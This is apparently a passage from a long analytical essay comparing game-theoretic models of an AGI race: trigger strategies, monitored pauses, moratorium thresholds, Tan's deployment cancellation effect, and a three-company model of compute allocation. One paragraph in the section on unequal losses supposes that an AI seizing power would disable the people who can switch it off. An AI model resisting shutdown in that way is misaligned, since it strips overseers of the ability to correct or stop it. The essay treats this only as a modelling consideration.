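A country that cheats gets a head start for only one round, but the race it sets off will reduce its payoff by $c$ whenever AGI arrives. With second place worth 2 and $p$ at 0.9, the head start is worth 0.16 and the loss is 1. Restraint can therefore last even where the one-shot game was a prisoner's dilemma. But repeated play makes competition worse in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, which models the United States and China starting from a dilemma in which each sabotages the other. Powerful new weapons and the option of striking first also worsen competition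 in that model. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds risks that accumulate over time.

A trigger strategy works only if each side finds out soon enough that the other has cheated. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each stop for good at any time, and note that the players may also be states. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would want to stop if its rival's technology stayed fixed, because a firm that stops there can count on its rival to follow. If detection is slow, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium.

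Trust also matters. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm fears its rival may be the kind that never stops. If this fear is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are equilibria, and faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first.

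The threat to start racing again must also be credible, and making second place better can weaken that credibility. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), two governments agree to pause and pay for monitoring, but either may still advance in secret. Each values survival at 1 and control of AI at a further 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. After development costs, a government gets 2.5 from a joint pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that the other doesn't answer, 1.0 from an open race and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances.

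Without monitoring, the choice between racing and pausing is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, because getting caught cuts a cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. Gan finds that mutual racing remains an equilibrium even under the agreement. In the main example, both governments would pay for enough monitoring to sustain the agreement for about 19 months. After that, the growth of computing power would let a cheat catch up too quickly.

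In this model, a government that loses the race gets only the value of survival, which is 1 out of a possible 5. Suppose that survival were worth 2 and control 3. A government would still do better by advancing secretly than by joining a pause, at 3.2 against 2.95. But the other government would now get 1.4 by waiting and 1.3 by racing, so it would not carry out its threat to race. One government could break the agreement and expect the other to tolerate it. This situation, which game theorists call chicken, arises in the example when second place is worth between 1.8 and about 2.6. Below that range, the threat is credible, and above it, neither government wants to cheat. A modest increase in the value of second place could therefore destroy an agreement that had depended on fear of losing.

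### A moratorium and four worlds

Roussel and colleagues ask whether two self-interested states could both want a moratorium on superintelligence. A state gets 1 for a safe win, $1-W$ for a safe loss and $-C$ for a catastrophe. $W$ is the first-mover gap. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, so its AI never causes a catastrophe. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, which leaves a 15% risk. If state $i$ chooses safety level $s_i$ and its rival chooses $s_j$, its expected utility is

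$$EU_i = P(\text{win})\,[s_i-(1-s_i)C] + P(\text{lose})\,[s_j(1-W)-(1-s_j)C].$$

The risk thus depends on how careful the winner was, and a state that pauses and still wins has nothing to fear.

The chances of winning depend on the front-runner's lead $\Delta$ and on a measure of uncertainty, $\sigma$. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma})$. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by $k=e^{(1-s)/\sigma}$, where $s$ is the safety level of a racing state. When $\sigma$ is 0.1, $k$ is about 4.5, so a state level with its rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing while the rival pauses.

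Two thresholds then determine what a state does. The cooperation threshold is the lowest $C$ at which it will pause if its rival pauses. The unilateral threshold is the lowest $C$ at which it will pause even if its rival races. If $P$ is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, the thresholds are

$$C_{\text{coop}} = \frac{W(1-P)}{1-s}\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)-1, \qquad C_{\text{alone}} = \frac{sW(1-P)}{1-s}(k-1)-1.$$

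Suppose two states are evenly matched and second place is worth nothing to either, so $W=1$. If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races against a paused rival can expect $0.82 \times (0.85-0.15C)$, which falls below 0.5 once $C$ exceeds about 1.6. If the rival is racing, pausing is better only once $C$ exceeds about 8.9, meaning that a catastrophe is nearly nine times as bad as winning is good. This threshold is much higher because pausing alone lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, since the racing rival will probably win, and cuts the pausing state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%.

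If second place is worth 0.3, then $W=0.7$ and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A better second place therefore makes it easier both to match a pause and to pause alone.

Roussel and colleagues use the thresholds to define four strategic worlds. In Preemption, racing is the only stable outcome. In Trust, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because racing is its best chance of catching up. The table gives the range of $C$ for each world when $\sigma$ is 0.1.

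| Front-runner's chance if both choose alike | Value of second place | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 50% | 0.3 | below 0.8 | 0.8–5.9 | none | above 5.9 |
| 73% | 0 | below 2.8 | 2.8–4.3 | none | above 4.3 |
| 88% | 0 | below 1.4 | none | 1.4–3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 88% | 0.3 | below 0.6 | none | 0.6–2.2 | above 2.2 |

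Subversion appears only when the front-runner's chance of winning is above about 79%. In the fourth row, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The front-runner doesn't race in response, because it is still the favourite and prefers to avoid the added risk of racing.

Unlike in the RAND model, a good enough second place can remove the racing equilibrium in this model. For evenly matched states, the unilateral threshold falls below zero once second place is worth more than about 0.9, so each state should pause whatever its rival does, even if a catastrophe is no worse than 0.

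### How far to trust the thresholds

The thresholds are sensitive to numbers that nobody has measured. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Those answers concern advanced AI in general, not how much riskier racing is than pausing. In the model, this risk also determines how much speed a state gains by cutting corners. Doubling it to 30% lowers the cooperation threshold at $W=1$ from 1.6 to 0.6 but raises the unilateral threshold from 8.9 to about 21, because a state that pauses alone falls much further behind.

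Uncertainty matters even more than the value of second place. At $W=1$, doubling $\sigma$ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe $\sigma$ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always builds it, so $\sigma$ in effect measures how much luck determines the winner. A larger $\sigma$ makes a small lead or a burst of speed less decisive, which gives the states less reason to race.

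They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing open letters, polls, new safety institutes and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries acknowledged catastrophic risks from frontier AI. This is evidence that $C$ has risen, but it gives little indication of whether any government's $C$ is closer to 1 or to 10.

The word "moratorium" is misleading too, because when both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, with perfect safety. The outcome is closer to a slow, careful race than to a ban. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, where a joint pause means that nobody builds anything, making second place less bad can make a truce less attractive. Suppose that losing is half as bad as winning is good, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. Both sides would prefer racing together to a truce whenever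 the chance of doom is below about 2.7%. If losing were as bad as winning is good, they would always prefer the truce.

### A catastrophe that leaves people something

Roussel and colleagues treat $C$ as a cost, but the formulas also work if $C$ is negative, meaning that people keep something of value after losing control. Both thresholds depend only on the ratio $W/(1+C)$, which is the rescaled enmity of the Armstrong model. For evenly matched states with $\sigma = 0.1$, a state will match a pause if the ratio is below about 0.39 and will pause alone if it is below about 0.10.

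For a joint pause to be stable, second place must be worth at least 0.61 if a catastrophe is worth 0, 0.73 if people would keep something worth 0.3 after a catastrophe, and 0.23 if a catastrophe is worth −1. As in the expected-value rule, a milder takeover strengthens the case for racing.

The RAND model gives the same result more simply, since anything people keep after a catastrophe reduces $c$. With second place worth 6, the coordination game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma once $c$ falls below 0.8, so a catastrophe only a fifth less severe than in the original example would make restraint unstable.

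### More than one state builds the AI

Both models end when the first state builds its AI. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might carry on and build its own, which would change both the risk and the incentives. If it does, and each AI built by a racing state carries its own 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone, the total risk is 15% if one state races and about 28% if both do.

For evenly matched states with $W=1$, the cooperation threshold falls from 1.6 to 1.3, and the unilateral threshold falls from 8.9 to 1.6. With second place worth 0.3, they fall to about 0.6 and 0.8. A joint pause becomes the only stable outcome over most of what was the Trust world, where the states had to rely on each other's good faith. This happens because a state that joins a race now adds a new danger instead of replacing its rival's.

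The same change removes the racing equilibrium from the RAND model when second place is good. Suppose the cost is 1 if one country accelerates and 2 if both do. If second place is worth 6, a country whose rival is racing gets 6.2 by holding back and 6.0 by racing too. If second place is worth 2, it gets 3.4 by holding back and 4.0 by racing, so the dilemma remains. A comment under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* similarly notes that a joint pause can become the only equilibrium if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause doom.

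This depends on the second AI adding a danger of its own. The post assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so a second builder adds no danger and the original thresholds still hold. The conclusion also depends on how much of the added danger falls on the state that creates it, which is why a similar change made races more dangerous in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

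### States that value the outcomes differently

In both models, the two states have the same values, and Abraham and colleagues also assume that the states agree about the risks. But these researchers cite evidence that the United States may be focusing on building frontier models while China focuses on spreading their use. If so, China might mind coming second less than the United States does.

Suppose that second place is worth 2 to the United States and 6 to China, with the other RAND numbers as before. The United States should accelerate regardless of what China does. China should hold back if the United States does, but accelerate if the United States accelerates. So both race and get payoffs of 5 and 7, although joint restraint would have given them 6 and 8. Raising the value of second place for the United States from 2 to 6 makes joint restraint possible, while raising it for China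 from 6 to 9 changes nothing. Efforts to improve second place therefore have to improve it for the state that minds losing more.

The model by Roussel and colleagues gives much the same result. Suppose two states are evenly matched, and one has $W=1$ and $C=1$. That state will race whatever the other does. If the other has $W=0.7$ and $C=3$, it would pause if its rival did, but it will race because its rival is racing. It will pause alone only if its $C$ is above 5.9, and it then faces an 82% chance that its rival wins and a 12% chance of catastrophe.

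*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and urges the United States to avoid provoking it. In the example, this advice is good only if the United States can come to see second place as tolerable, or the danger as greater than it had thought. An American government that values second place at 2 and puts the cost of acceleration at 1 would race even if it were certain that China would not.

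## When to deploy: a model in which the size of the catastrophe cancels out

Economists usually expect investors to wait when a mistake would be costly and irreversible. David Tan, a finance researcher, argues that this fails in the last stage of an AI race, when an actor has a working system, isn't sure it is safe, and must decide whether to deploy it before a rival deploys its own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he circulated in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, presents a model in which the size of a possible catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy, even if it would ruin them both.

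### Leading and following

Tan treats AGI as an asset whose value $V$ changes unpredictably as the technology develops. Either of two actors can deploy it at any time. Whoever deploys first is the leader and pays a cost $I$, and the other becomes the follower. The AI is safe with probability $\pi$, in which case the follower gets a share $S$ of its value and the leader gets the rest. If the AI isn't safe, each actor suffers ruin at a cost of $D$. Their expected payoffs are

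$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

An actor would rather lead than follow when $L > F$. The term $(1-\pi)D$ appears in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison, leaving

$$(1-2S)\pi V > I, \quad\text{that is,}\quad V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}.$$

This deployment threshold doesn't contain $D$, a result Tan calls the cancellation effect. The follower suffers the same ruin as the leader, so coming second offers no protection.

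Suppose that $I=10$, $D=100$ and $\pi=0.8$, and that the follower gets nothing. The actors then deploy once AGI is worth 12.5. At that value, the leader's expected prize is 10, which just covers its cost, and the leader and follower each have an expected loss from ruin of 20. If $D$ were 1,000, each would expect to lose 200, but they would still deploy at 12.5.

Neither actor wants to deploy so early, but each expects the other to deploy first. If one plans to deploy when AGI is worth 60, the other does better by deploying at 59, since it would otherwise be the follower. The first actor then prefers 58, and so on down to 12.5, where leading is no better than following.

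Two other thresholds show how early this is. A leader breaks even, counting its own expected ruin, when

$$V = \frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi},$$

which is 37.5 in the example. A social planner, meaning an imaginary decision-maker who maximises the two actors' combined payoff, counts ruin twice and deploys only when

$$V = \frac{I+2(1-\pi)D}{\pi},$$

which is 62.5. Even the planner ignores everyone except the two actors, so a threshold that counted the rest of the world's losses would be higher still.

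Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the suicide region, where an actor deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A larger $D$ raises the break-even threshold but does not change the deployment threshold, so the region widens. Its width is the break-even threshold minus the deployment threshold, which in the example grows by 0.25 for every unit added to $D$. The paper reverses the sign by subtracting the break-even threshold from the deployment threshold, which gives a negative number that falls as $D$ rises, but this error does not affect its conclusion.

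The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a policy version of the argument, holds that states race because they see certain defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. The formal model doesn't depend on this ranking. In it, a follower who gets nothing from a safe AI has a payoff of 0, far better than the −100 of ruin. The actors still race because staying behind wouldn't make ruin any less likely.

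### What the follower's share changes

The follower's share $S$ is the intermediate outcome in this model. Tan thinks it would be close to zero for AGI, because he expects the first mover to dominate every domain. A larger share lowers the leader's prize and raises the follower's by the same amount, so it narrows the gap between them twice over. To find the share at which competing actors would deploy when the planner would, set the two thresholds equal and cancel $\pi$:

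$$\frac{I}{1-2S} = I+2(1-\pi)D.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-2S$ and solving for $S$ gives

$$S^* = \frac{(1-\pi)D}{I+2(1-\pi)D}.$$

In the example, this share is 20/50, or 0.4. The deployment threshold is then $10/(0.2 \times 0.8) = 62.5$, the same threshold the planner would choose.

| Follower's share | Deployment threshold | Break-even threshold | Planner's threshold | Chance of safety needed to close the region |
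|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 15.6 | 41.7 | 62.5 | 98.8% |
| 0.2 | 20.8 | 46.9 | 62.5 | 96.7% |
| 0.3 | 31.3 | 53.6 | 62.5 | 92.5% |
| 0.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 80% |

All three thresholds meet at 0.4. At that point, leading and following have equal values that sum to zero, so each is worth zero.

Increasing the share from 0 to 0.2 raises the deployment threshold by only about 8, while increasing it from 0.2 to 0.4 raises it by about 42. A windfall clause that gave away a tenth of the prize would therefore hardly delay deployment, much as it hardly reduced the risk in the Armstrong model. The share needed also depends on $D$. If $D$ were 1,000, $S^*$ would be 0.49, and actors with a share of 0.4 would deploy at 62.5, while the planner would wait for 512.5.

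A share above $S^*$ makes actors wait longer than the planner would. At a share of 0.45, the deployment threshold is 125. At 0.5, following is always better than leading, because the follower gets half the prize without paying for it, so each actor may hold out for the other to go first. Tan regards some extra waiting as a useful margin for error, since people can recover the benefits they forgo by waiting but can't recover from ruin. This holds for lost profits, but people who die waiting for a cure can't benefit from it later.

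The last column of the table applies a result from Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, which corrects Tan's condition for the suicide region to exist. The region exists when

$$D > \frac{IS}{(1-2S)(1-\pi)}.$$

If the follower gets nothing, any risk of ruin is enough. Kapelko proposes a voluntary body that would match AI labs that want to share computing power or data, charge them a fee, and spend the money on alignment research to raise $\pi$. His proof that this would eventually close the region assumes that the follower gets something. It also assumes that the research doesn't speed up AI itself too much, which is hard to guarantee.

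### Charging the leader

Tan's other remedy is to make the leader pay a cost that the follower doesn't. If a regulator holds the leader liable for an amount $D_{\text{private}}$ when its AI proves unsafe, the deployment threshold becomes

$$V = \frac{I+(1-\pi)D_{\text{private}}}{(1-2S)\pi}.$$

When the follower gets nothing, the liability needed to reach the planner's threshold is $2D$, or 200 in the example. The leader's own ruin cancels out of its decision, so the liability must account for both actors' losses.

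Tan concedes that nobody could pay twice the cost of global ruin, and a true catastrophe would leave no one to receive the money. He therefore proposes that developers deposit money in advance, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. A developer would forfeit the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

A penalty of this kind can be much smaller than the formula suggests if it is sure to be imposed. A sure loss of 40 deters the leader as much as a 20% chance of losing 200, and a sure loss of 10 is enough to double the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 25. But someone must be able to enforce the penalty. Kapelko objects that no authority stands above the competing states, so the scheme looks more practical for companies under one government than for the United States and China.

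Liability also does not improve the follower's position. A leader facing the full liability waits until 62.5 and still deploys at an expected loss of 20, because it would also lose 20 by following. Under an equal-value share of 0.4, both actors expect to break even.

### When ruin is worse for one side

Tan assumes that both actors lose the same amount in a catastrophe and leaves unequal losses to later research. Unequal losses wouldn't by themselves undo the cancellation. If China would lose 50 and the United States 150 no matter which of them deployed, each country's loss would be the same whether it led or followed, so it would still drop out of the comparison. The result changes only if an actor's loss depends on whether it led or followed.

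The following extension, which is not in Tan's paper, allows for that. Let an AI takeover cost an actor $D_L$ if it was the leader and $D_F$ if it was the follower. The deployment threshold is then

$$V = \frac{I+(1-\pi)(D_L-D_F)}{(1-2S)\pi}.$$

With the earlier numbers and $D_F=100$, a leader that expects to lose 80 in a takeover deploys at 7.5 instead of 12.5. A leader that expects to lose 50 deploys as soon as AGI is worth anything, and one that expects to lose 120 waits until 17.5.

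A leader might expect to keep more than its rival because it thinks its AI would retain some loyalty to its makers, or because it expects to see trouble coming and protect itself. It might instead fare worse, since an AI seizing power has the most reason to disable the people who can switch it off. There is little evidence either way, but the leader's belief that it would do better is enough to bring deployment forward.

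A takeover that becomes milder for both actors equally does not change when they deploy. If $D$ falls from 100 to 50 for both, they still deploy at 12.5, while the planner's threshold falls from 62.5 to 37.5. In Tan's model, a milder takeover therefore makes early deployment less harmful but no more likely, whereas it strengthened the case for racing under the expected-value rule in the first section.

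Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons fits the same formula. In a nuclear standoff, a country that refrains from striking first can expect to survive, so $D_F$ is 0. The threshold for a first strike is 37.5 and rises with $D$, so fear of destruction deters countries from striking. Tan's doubts about deterrence in an AI race depend on the assumption that waiting is just as dangerous for a country as deploying.

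### The actor that thinks itself safer

Ruin also returns to the decision if the actors' systems differ in safety. Suppose the follower gets nothing, and an actor believes that its own AI would be safe with probability $\pi_{\text{self}}$ and its rival's with probability $\pi_{\text{rival}}$. The advantage of leading is then

$$L-F = \pi_{\text{self}}V - I + D(\pi_{\text{self}}-\pi_{\text{rival}}).$$

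Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, which is the harm the actor expects to prevent by deploying in its rival's place. An actor that puts its own safety at 80% and its rival's at 75% has a premium of 5 when $D$ is 100, and it deploys at a value of 6.25. If $D$ doubles, so does the premium, and the actor deploys at any positive value. So among actors who each think they are the safer one, those who think a catastrophe would be worst have the most reason to deploy early.

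Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each defended their own company's advance as a safeguard against less responsible rivals. They can't all be safer than one another, but the argument isn't a fallacy, because deploying a safer system first does lower the danger if a reckless rival really is about to deploy.

The premium doesn't account for the safety lost by hurrying. In Tan's model, the probability that an AI is safe after research time $\tau$ is $\pi(\tau)=1-e^{-\lambda\tau}$, where $\lambda$ is how fast research improves safety. If $\lambda$ is 0.4 per year, four years of research make an AI 80% likely to be safe, and three years make it 70% likely. If a rival's AI is 75% likely to be safe, an actor that deploys after three years instead of four to forestall it goes from being the safer of the two to the more dangerous.

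The formula also applies to an actor that thinks its rival is safer, though few developers describe themselves this way. If such an actor rates its rival at 85% and itself at 80%, it waits until AGI is worth 18.75, and it waits longer as $D$ grows.

### Why RAND reached the opposite answer

In the RAND model, a large enough shared loss lets two countries hold back together. Tan attributes the difference from his own model to timing. Abraham and colleagues study countries that have not yet chosen whether to race, whereas Tan's actors are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate.

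RAND's payoffs support Tan's result, since the shared loss cancels there too once the rival accelerates. Tan's actor faces the same risk whether it leads or follows, so the extra takeover risk in the expected-value rule is zero, and multiplying it by a larger catastrophe still gives zero.

Both actors could also wait. Tan doesn't give this outcome its own payoff, but his break-even test implies that it is worth 0. The table adds it to his payoffs for an AGI worth 40, where the follower gets nothing and each actor has an even chance of leading if both try to deploy at once.

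| | $D=100$ | $D=200$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |
| It deploys, the rival waits | 2 | −18 |
| It waits, the rival deploys | −20 | −40 |
| Both try to deploy | −9 | −29 |

When $D$ is 100, deploying is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When $D$ is 200, the game is a stag hunt, and an actor should wait if it thinks its rival is at least 38% likely to do the same. Doubling $D$ has made restraint possible, as in the RAND model, and has also moved an AGI worth 40 into the suicide region, which now runs from 12.5 to 62.5. The region is therefore also the range in which neither actor would want to break a truce it trusted, and a larger catastrophe widens that range.

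Such a truce is fragile if $V$ keeps rising. Once $V$ exceeds 62.5, deploying is the better choice even against a rival that is waiting, and an actor that sees this coming may move first, which restarts the undercutting. The truce can last only if something else changes in the meantime, such as the follower's share, the actors' ability to monitor each other, or the safety of the AI.

Tan's thresholds compare payoffs at a single instant, so they omit the value of waiting while safety improves, as *Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race*, an online version of Kapelko's paper, points out. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, a fifth year of research raises the chance of safety from 80% to 86%. If both actors wait for that year, each one's expected loss from ruin falls from 20 to about 13.5. The value of waiting that year increases with $D$.

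An actor that waits alone gets this benefit only if its rival can't or won't deploy in the meantime. Tan accepts this when he discusses monitoring. He argues that an actor that can verify its rival is a long way from a working system can ignore the race and weigh the risks as a monopolist would, even inside the suicide region. But he warns that a laggard that sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

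Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, describes a case in between. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its AI, and the least restricted system determines the risk for everyone. A developer that is more cautious than its rival can loosen its restrictions to the rival's level without adding any danger, so the size of the catastrophe cancels out of that decision. Loosening them further does add danger, so the size of the catastrophe then matters. All the developers end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the developer that values victory most.

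Polborn's historical example is the fear in 1942 that an atomic explosion might set fire to the ocean or the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. His preference was a reason to stop only if stopping would have made an atomic explosion less likely. If Germany had been certain to test its own bomb, American restraint would have changed who took the risk but not the danger to humanity.

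In the AI race, a rival's response to restraint matters as much as its intentions. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to a slower, safer pace leads its competitors to slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Restraint then lowers the risk, so the size of the catastrophe no longer cancels out. It also doesn't cancel out in the model by Roussel and colleagues, because a state that pauses alone may still win with a safe AI.

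Tan's result holds for an actor whose rival is ready to deploy an equally dangerous system at that moment. An actor with a lead of several months is not in that position, and governments and companies face most of their decisions before a rival is ready to deploy.

### Warning shots

Tan doubts that a warning shot, a limited AI disaster equivalent to Chernobyl, would slow the race, though many people hope one would frighten governments into cooperating. His examples include a market crash set off by a trading program and an AI that cuts power to hospitals to balance the grid. Such a disaster might persuade both actors that $D$ is larger than they had thought, but their deployment threshold doesn't depend on $D$. If each thinks itself the safer one, the saviour premium grows and they deploy sooner. On his account, a warning shot helps only if it leads governments to impose liability or share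 the prize.

This assumes that people would learn only how bad a disaster could be, but they would probably also conclude that one was more likely. If both actors lower their estimate of $\pi$ from 0.8 to 0.5, the deployment threshold rises from 12.5 to 20, because a less likely prize is worth less. The planner's threshold rises much more, from 62.5 to 220.

It would also matter whose AI had failed. Suppose an accident in one company's system lowers everyone's estimate of that company's safety to 70%, while its rival's stays at 80%. The company should wait until AGI is worth about 29, but its rival should deploy at once, to stop a less careful company from winning the prize.

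Tan's evidence that fear doesn't restrain the race is that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction. But governments that disbelieved the warnings would also have sped up, as would countries in RAND's prisoner's dilemma that put a low figure on the shared harm. A better test would be a disaster that both governments took seriously while each could see that the other was not yet ready to deploy.

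## Three companies with a divided prize and a common danger

Long before a company has a system to deploy, it has to decide how much of its computing power to use to build one. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this decision for three competing companies. Only the winner gets a prize, but every company keeps a separate sum as long as there is no catastrophe. This sum plays the same role as the follower's share in Tan's deployment game. Changing its size shows how much of the race happens because losing is worth little.

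### How the model works

Each company divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and capability research, which means training stronger models. Safety research gets a fixed 5%. The companies start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish when they have AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time in between the "takeoff period". A company that puts 50% of its computing power into capability research finishes in 18 months. Halving that share delays the finish by only about four months, partly because computing power doubles every six months, so a slower company has more of it for the later work.

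A catastrophe at any one company destroys the stakes of all three. The hazard, or danger per month, rises as models become more capable and as capability advances faster, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down helps because it gives the companies time to learn, but it also prolongs their exposure to dangerous systems. If they learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add danger, and nobody in the model would slow down.

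If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps $B$ and the winner also gets $\Pi$. The prize share is the prize's part of the total:

$$\pi = \frac{\Pi}{\Pi + 3B}.$$

Gan sets it at 0.5, so the prize is worth $3B$. The winner ends up with $4B$ and each loser with $B$. In the notation of the first section, $w=1$, $l=0.25$ and $t=0$.

A head start makes a company more likely to win but does not guarantee it. Each month of lead raises its odds against any one rival by about 8%, and a company a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time. Gan chose this sensitivity, $\kappa = 0.075$ per month, so that racing companies would settle on a research share of exactly 50%.

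### The value of a month

Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which means an 11% probability of catastrophe. Gan defines the value of a month, $V$, as the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if the companies arrive one month later. When all three race at a 50% research share, $V$ is about 8.3%, and $V$ falls as they slow down.

Suppose one racing company is considering whether to arrive a month sooner. Getting paid earlier adds 0.25% to its expected payoff, and better odds of winning add another 2.5%. Against this gain of 2.75%, it adds a third of the hazard that would result if all three companies sped up. It therefore keeps accelerating until a third of $V$ equals 2.75%, which happens when $V$ is 8.25%. For $N$ companies and a monthly discount rate $r$, the condition is

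$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Now suppose a common rule sets the same research share for every company to maximise their combined payoff. When they all speed up equally, nobody's odds of winning change, so arriving a month sooner is worth only the 0.25% from earlier payment. The combined payoff also reflects the danger to all three stakes. Under this rule, the companies slow down until $V$ has fallen to 0.25%.

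The racing wedge is the difference between 8.25% and 0.25%, which is 8 percentage points. Half a point comes from the hazard externality. A company's speed endangers its rivals' stakes as well as its own, but the company ignores its rivals' losses. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

| | Value of a month where the companies settle | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
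|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each company counts all the harm it causes | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% in the top row from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as scenario values, not estimates. The other rows show what would follow if that scenario were right.

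The common rule almost stops capability research because delay does so little harm in this model. Gan counts only the companies' final stakes, so the model includes no loss to customers or to patients waiting for a cure when AI arrives four years later. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 47%.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

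The share of the risk reduction credited to removing the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. If speed no longer affected who won, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. That is 91% of the reduction that a common rule achieves, leaving 9% for the hazard externality. If the companies first had to count all the harm they cause, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%.

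The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so removing either one makes the other much weaker. The contest gives a company a gain of 2.5% for each month it saves. Because the company counts only a third of the harm, it will accept three times as much hazard for that gain, which gives the 7.5 points.

Gan also sets the full-speed risk at 25%, a figure that one group of forecasters gave for an AI takeover by 2100. The contest then explains 69% of the gap if removed first, 20% if removed second, and 44% on average. Gan refits the model so that the companies still choose a 50% research share, and with less danger to hold them back, a much weaker contest is enough to produce that choice. A year's lead now raises a company's odds against a rival by only about 12%, compared with 150% in the baseline. The result therefore isn't evidence that contests matter less when AI is safer.

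When the full-speed risk is below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality would push the companies past 50% even without a contest. The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months, so the baseline is near the edge of what the model can fit. If Gan keeps the original contest sensitivity instead of refitting it, a takeoff period of 9 or 12 months makes the companies race at the maximum research share of 95%.

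### When losing is worth more

The appendix varies the prize share while keeping the contest sensitivity fixed. In the last row below, speed doesn't affect who wins, which gives the same result as having no prize.

| Value of losing, if winning is worth 1 | Prize share | Research share | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 95% | 81.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% | 75.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 8.4% | 48.7% |
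| 1 | 0 | 0.33% | 11.8% |

Raising the value of losing from a quarter to half of the value of winning cuts the risk by 26 percentage points. The companies could do this by agreeing that the winner will split half the prize equally among all three. Splitting only a tenth of the prize would lower the risk to about 70%, so a small pledge has little effect here too. Even when losing is as good as winning, the risk is twice what it is under a common rule, because the hazard externality remains.

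Only the product of $\kappa$ and $\pi$ affects the companies' choices, so halving the effect of a head start lowers the risk exactly as much as halving the prize share. Rules that make it easy for customers to switch to a later, better model might therefore slow the race as much as a pledge to share profits. Because only the product matters, the same racing speed could result from a large prize that depends weakly on speed or a small one that depends strongly on it, and Gan had to assume which it was.

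Gan values a catastrophe at zero for everyone. If a catastrophe instead left each company with 30% of what it would otherwise expect, added hazard would reduce a company's expected payoff by only 70% as much. The company would then keep accelerating until the value of a month reached 8.25% divided by 0.7, or about 11.8%. That is high enough to push all three companies to the maximum research share and raise the risk to about 81%.

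### More companies

With the prize still worth $3B$, two companies choose a research share of 11% and run a 53% risk, while four choose 95% and run an 81% risk. An extra competitor gives each company one more rival to take the prize from and leads it to count a smaller part of the harm it causes.

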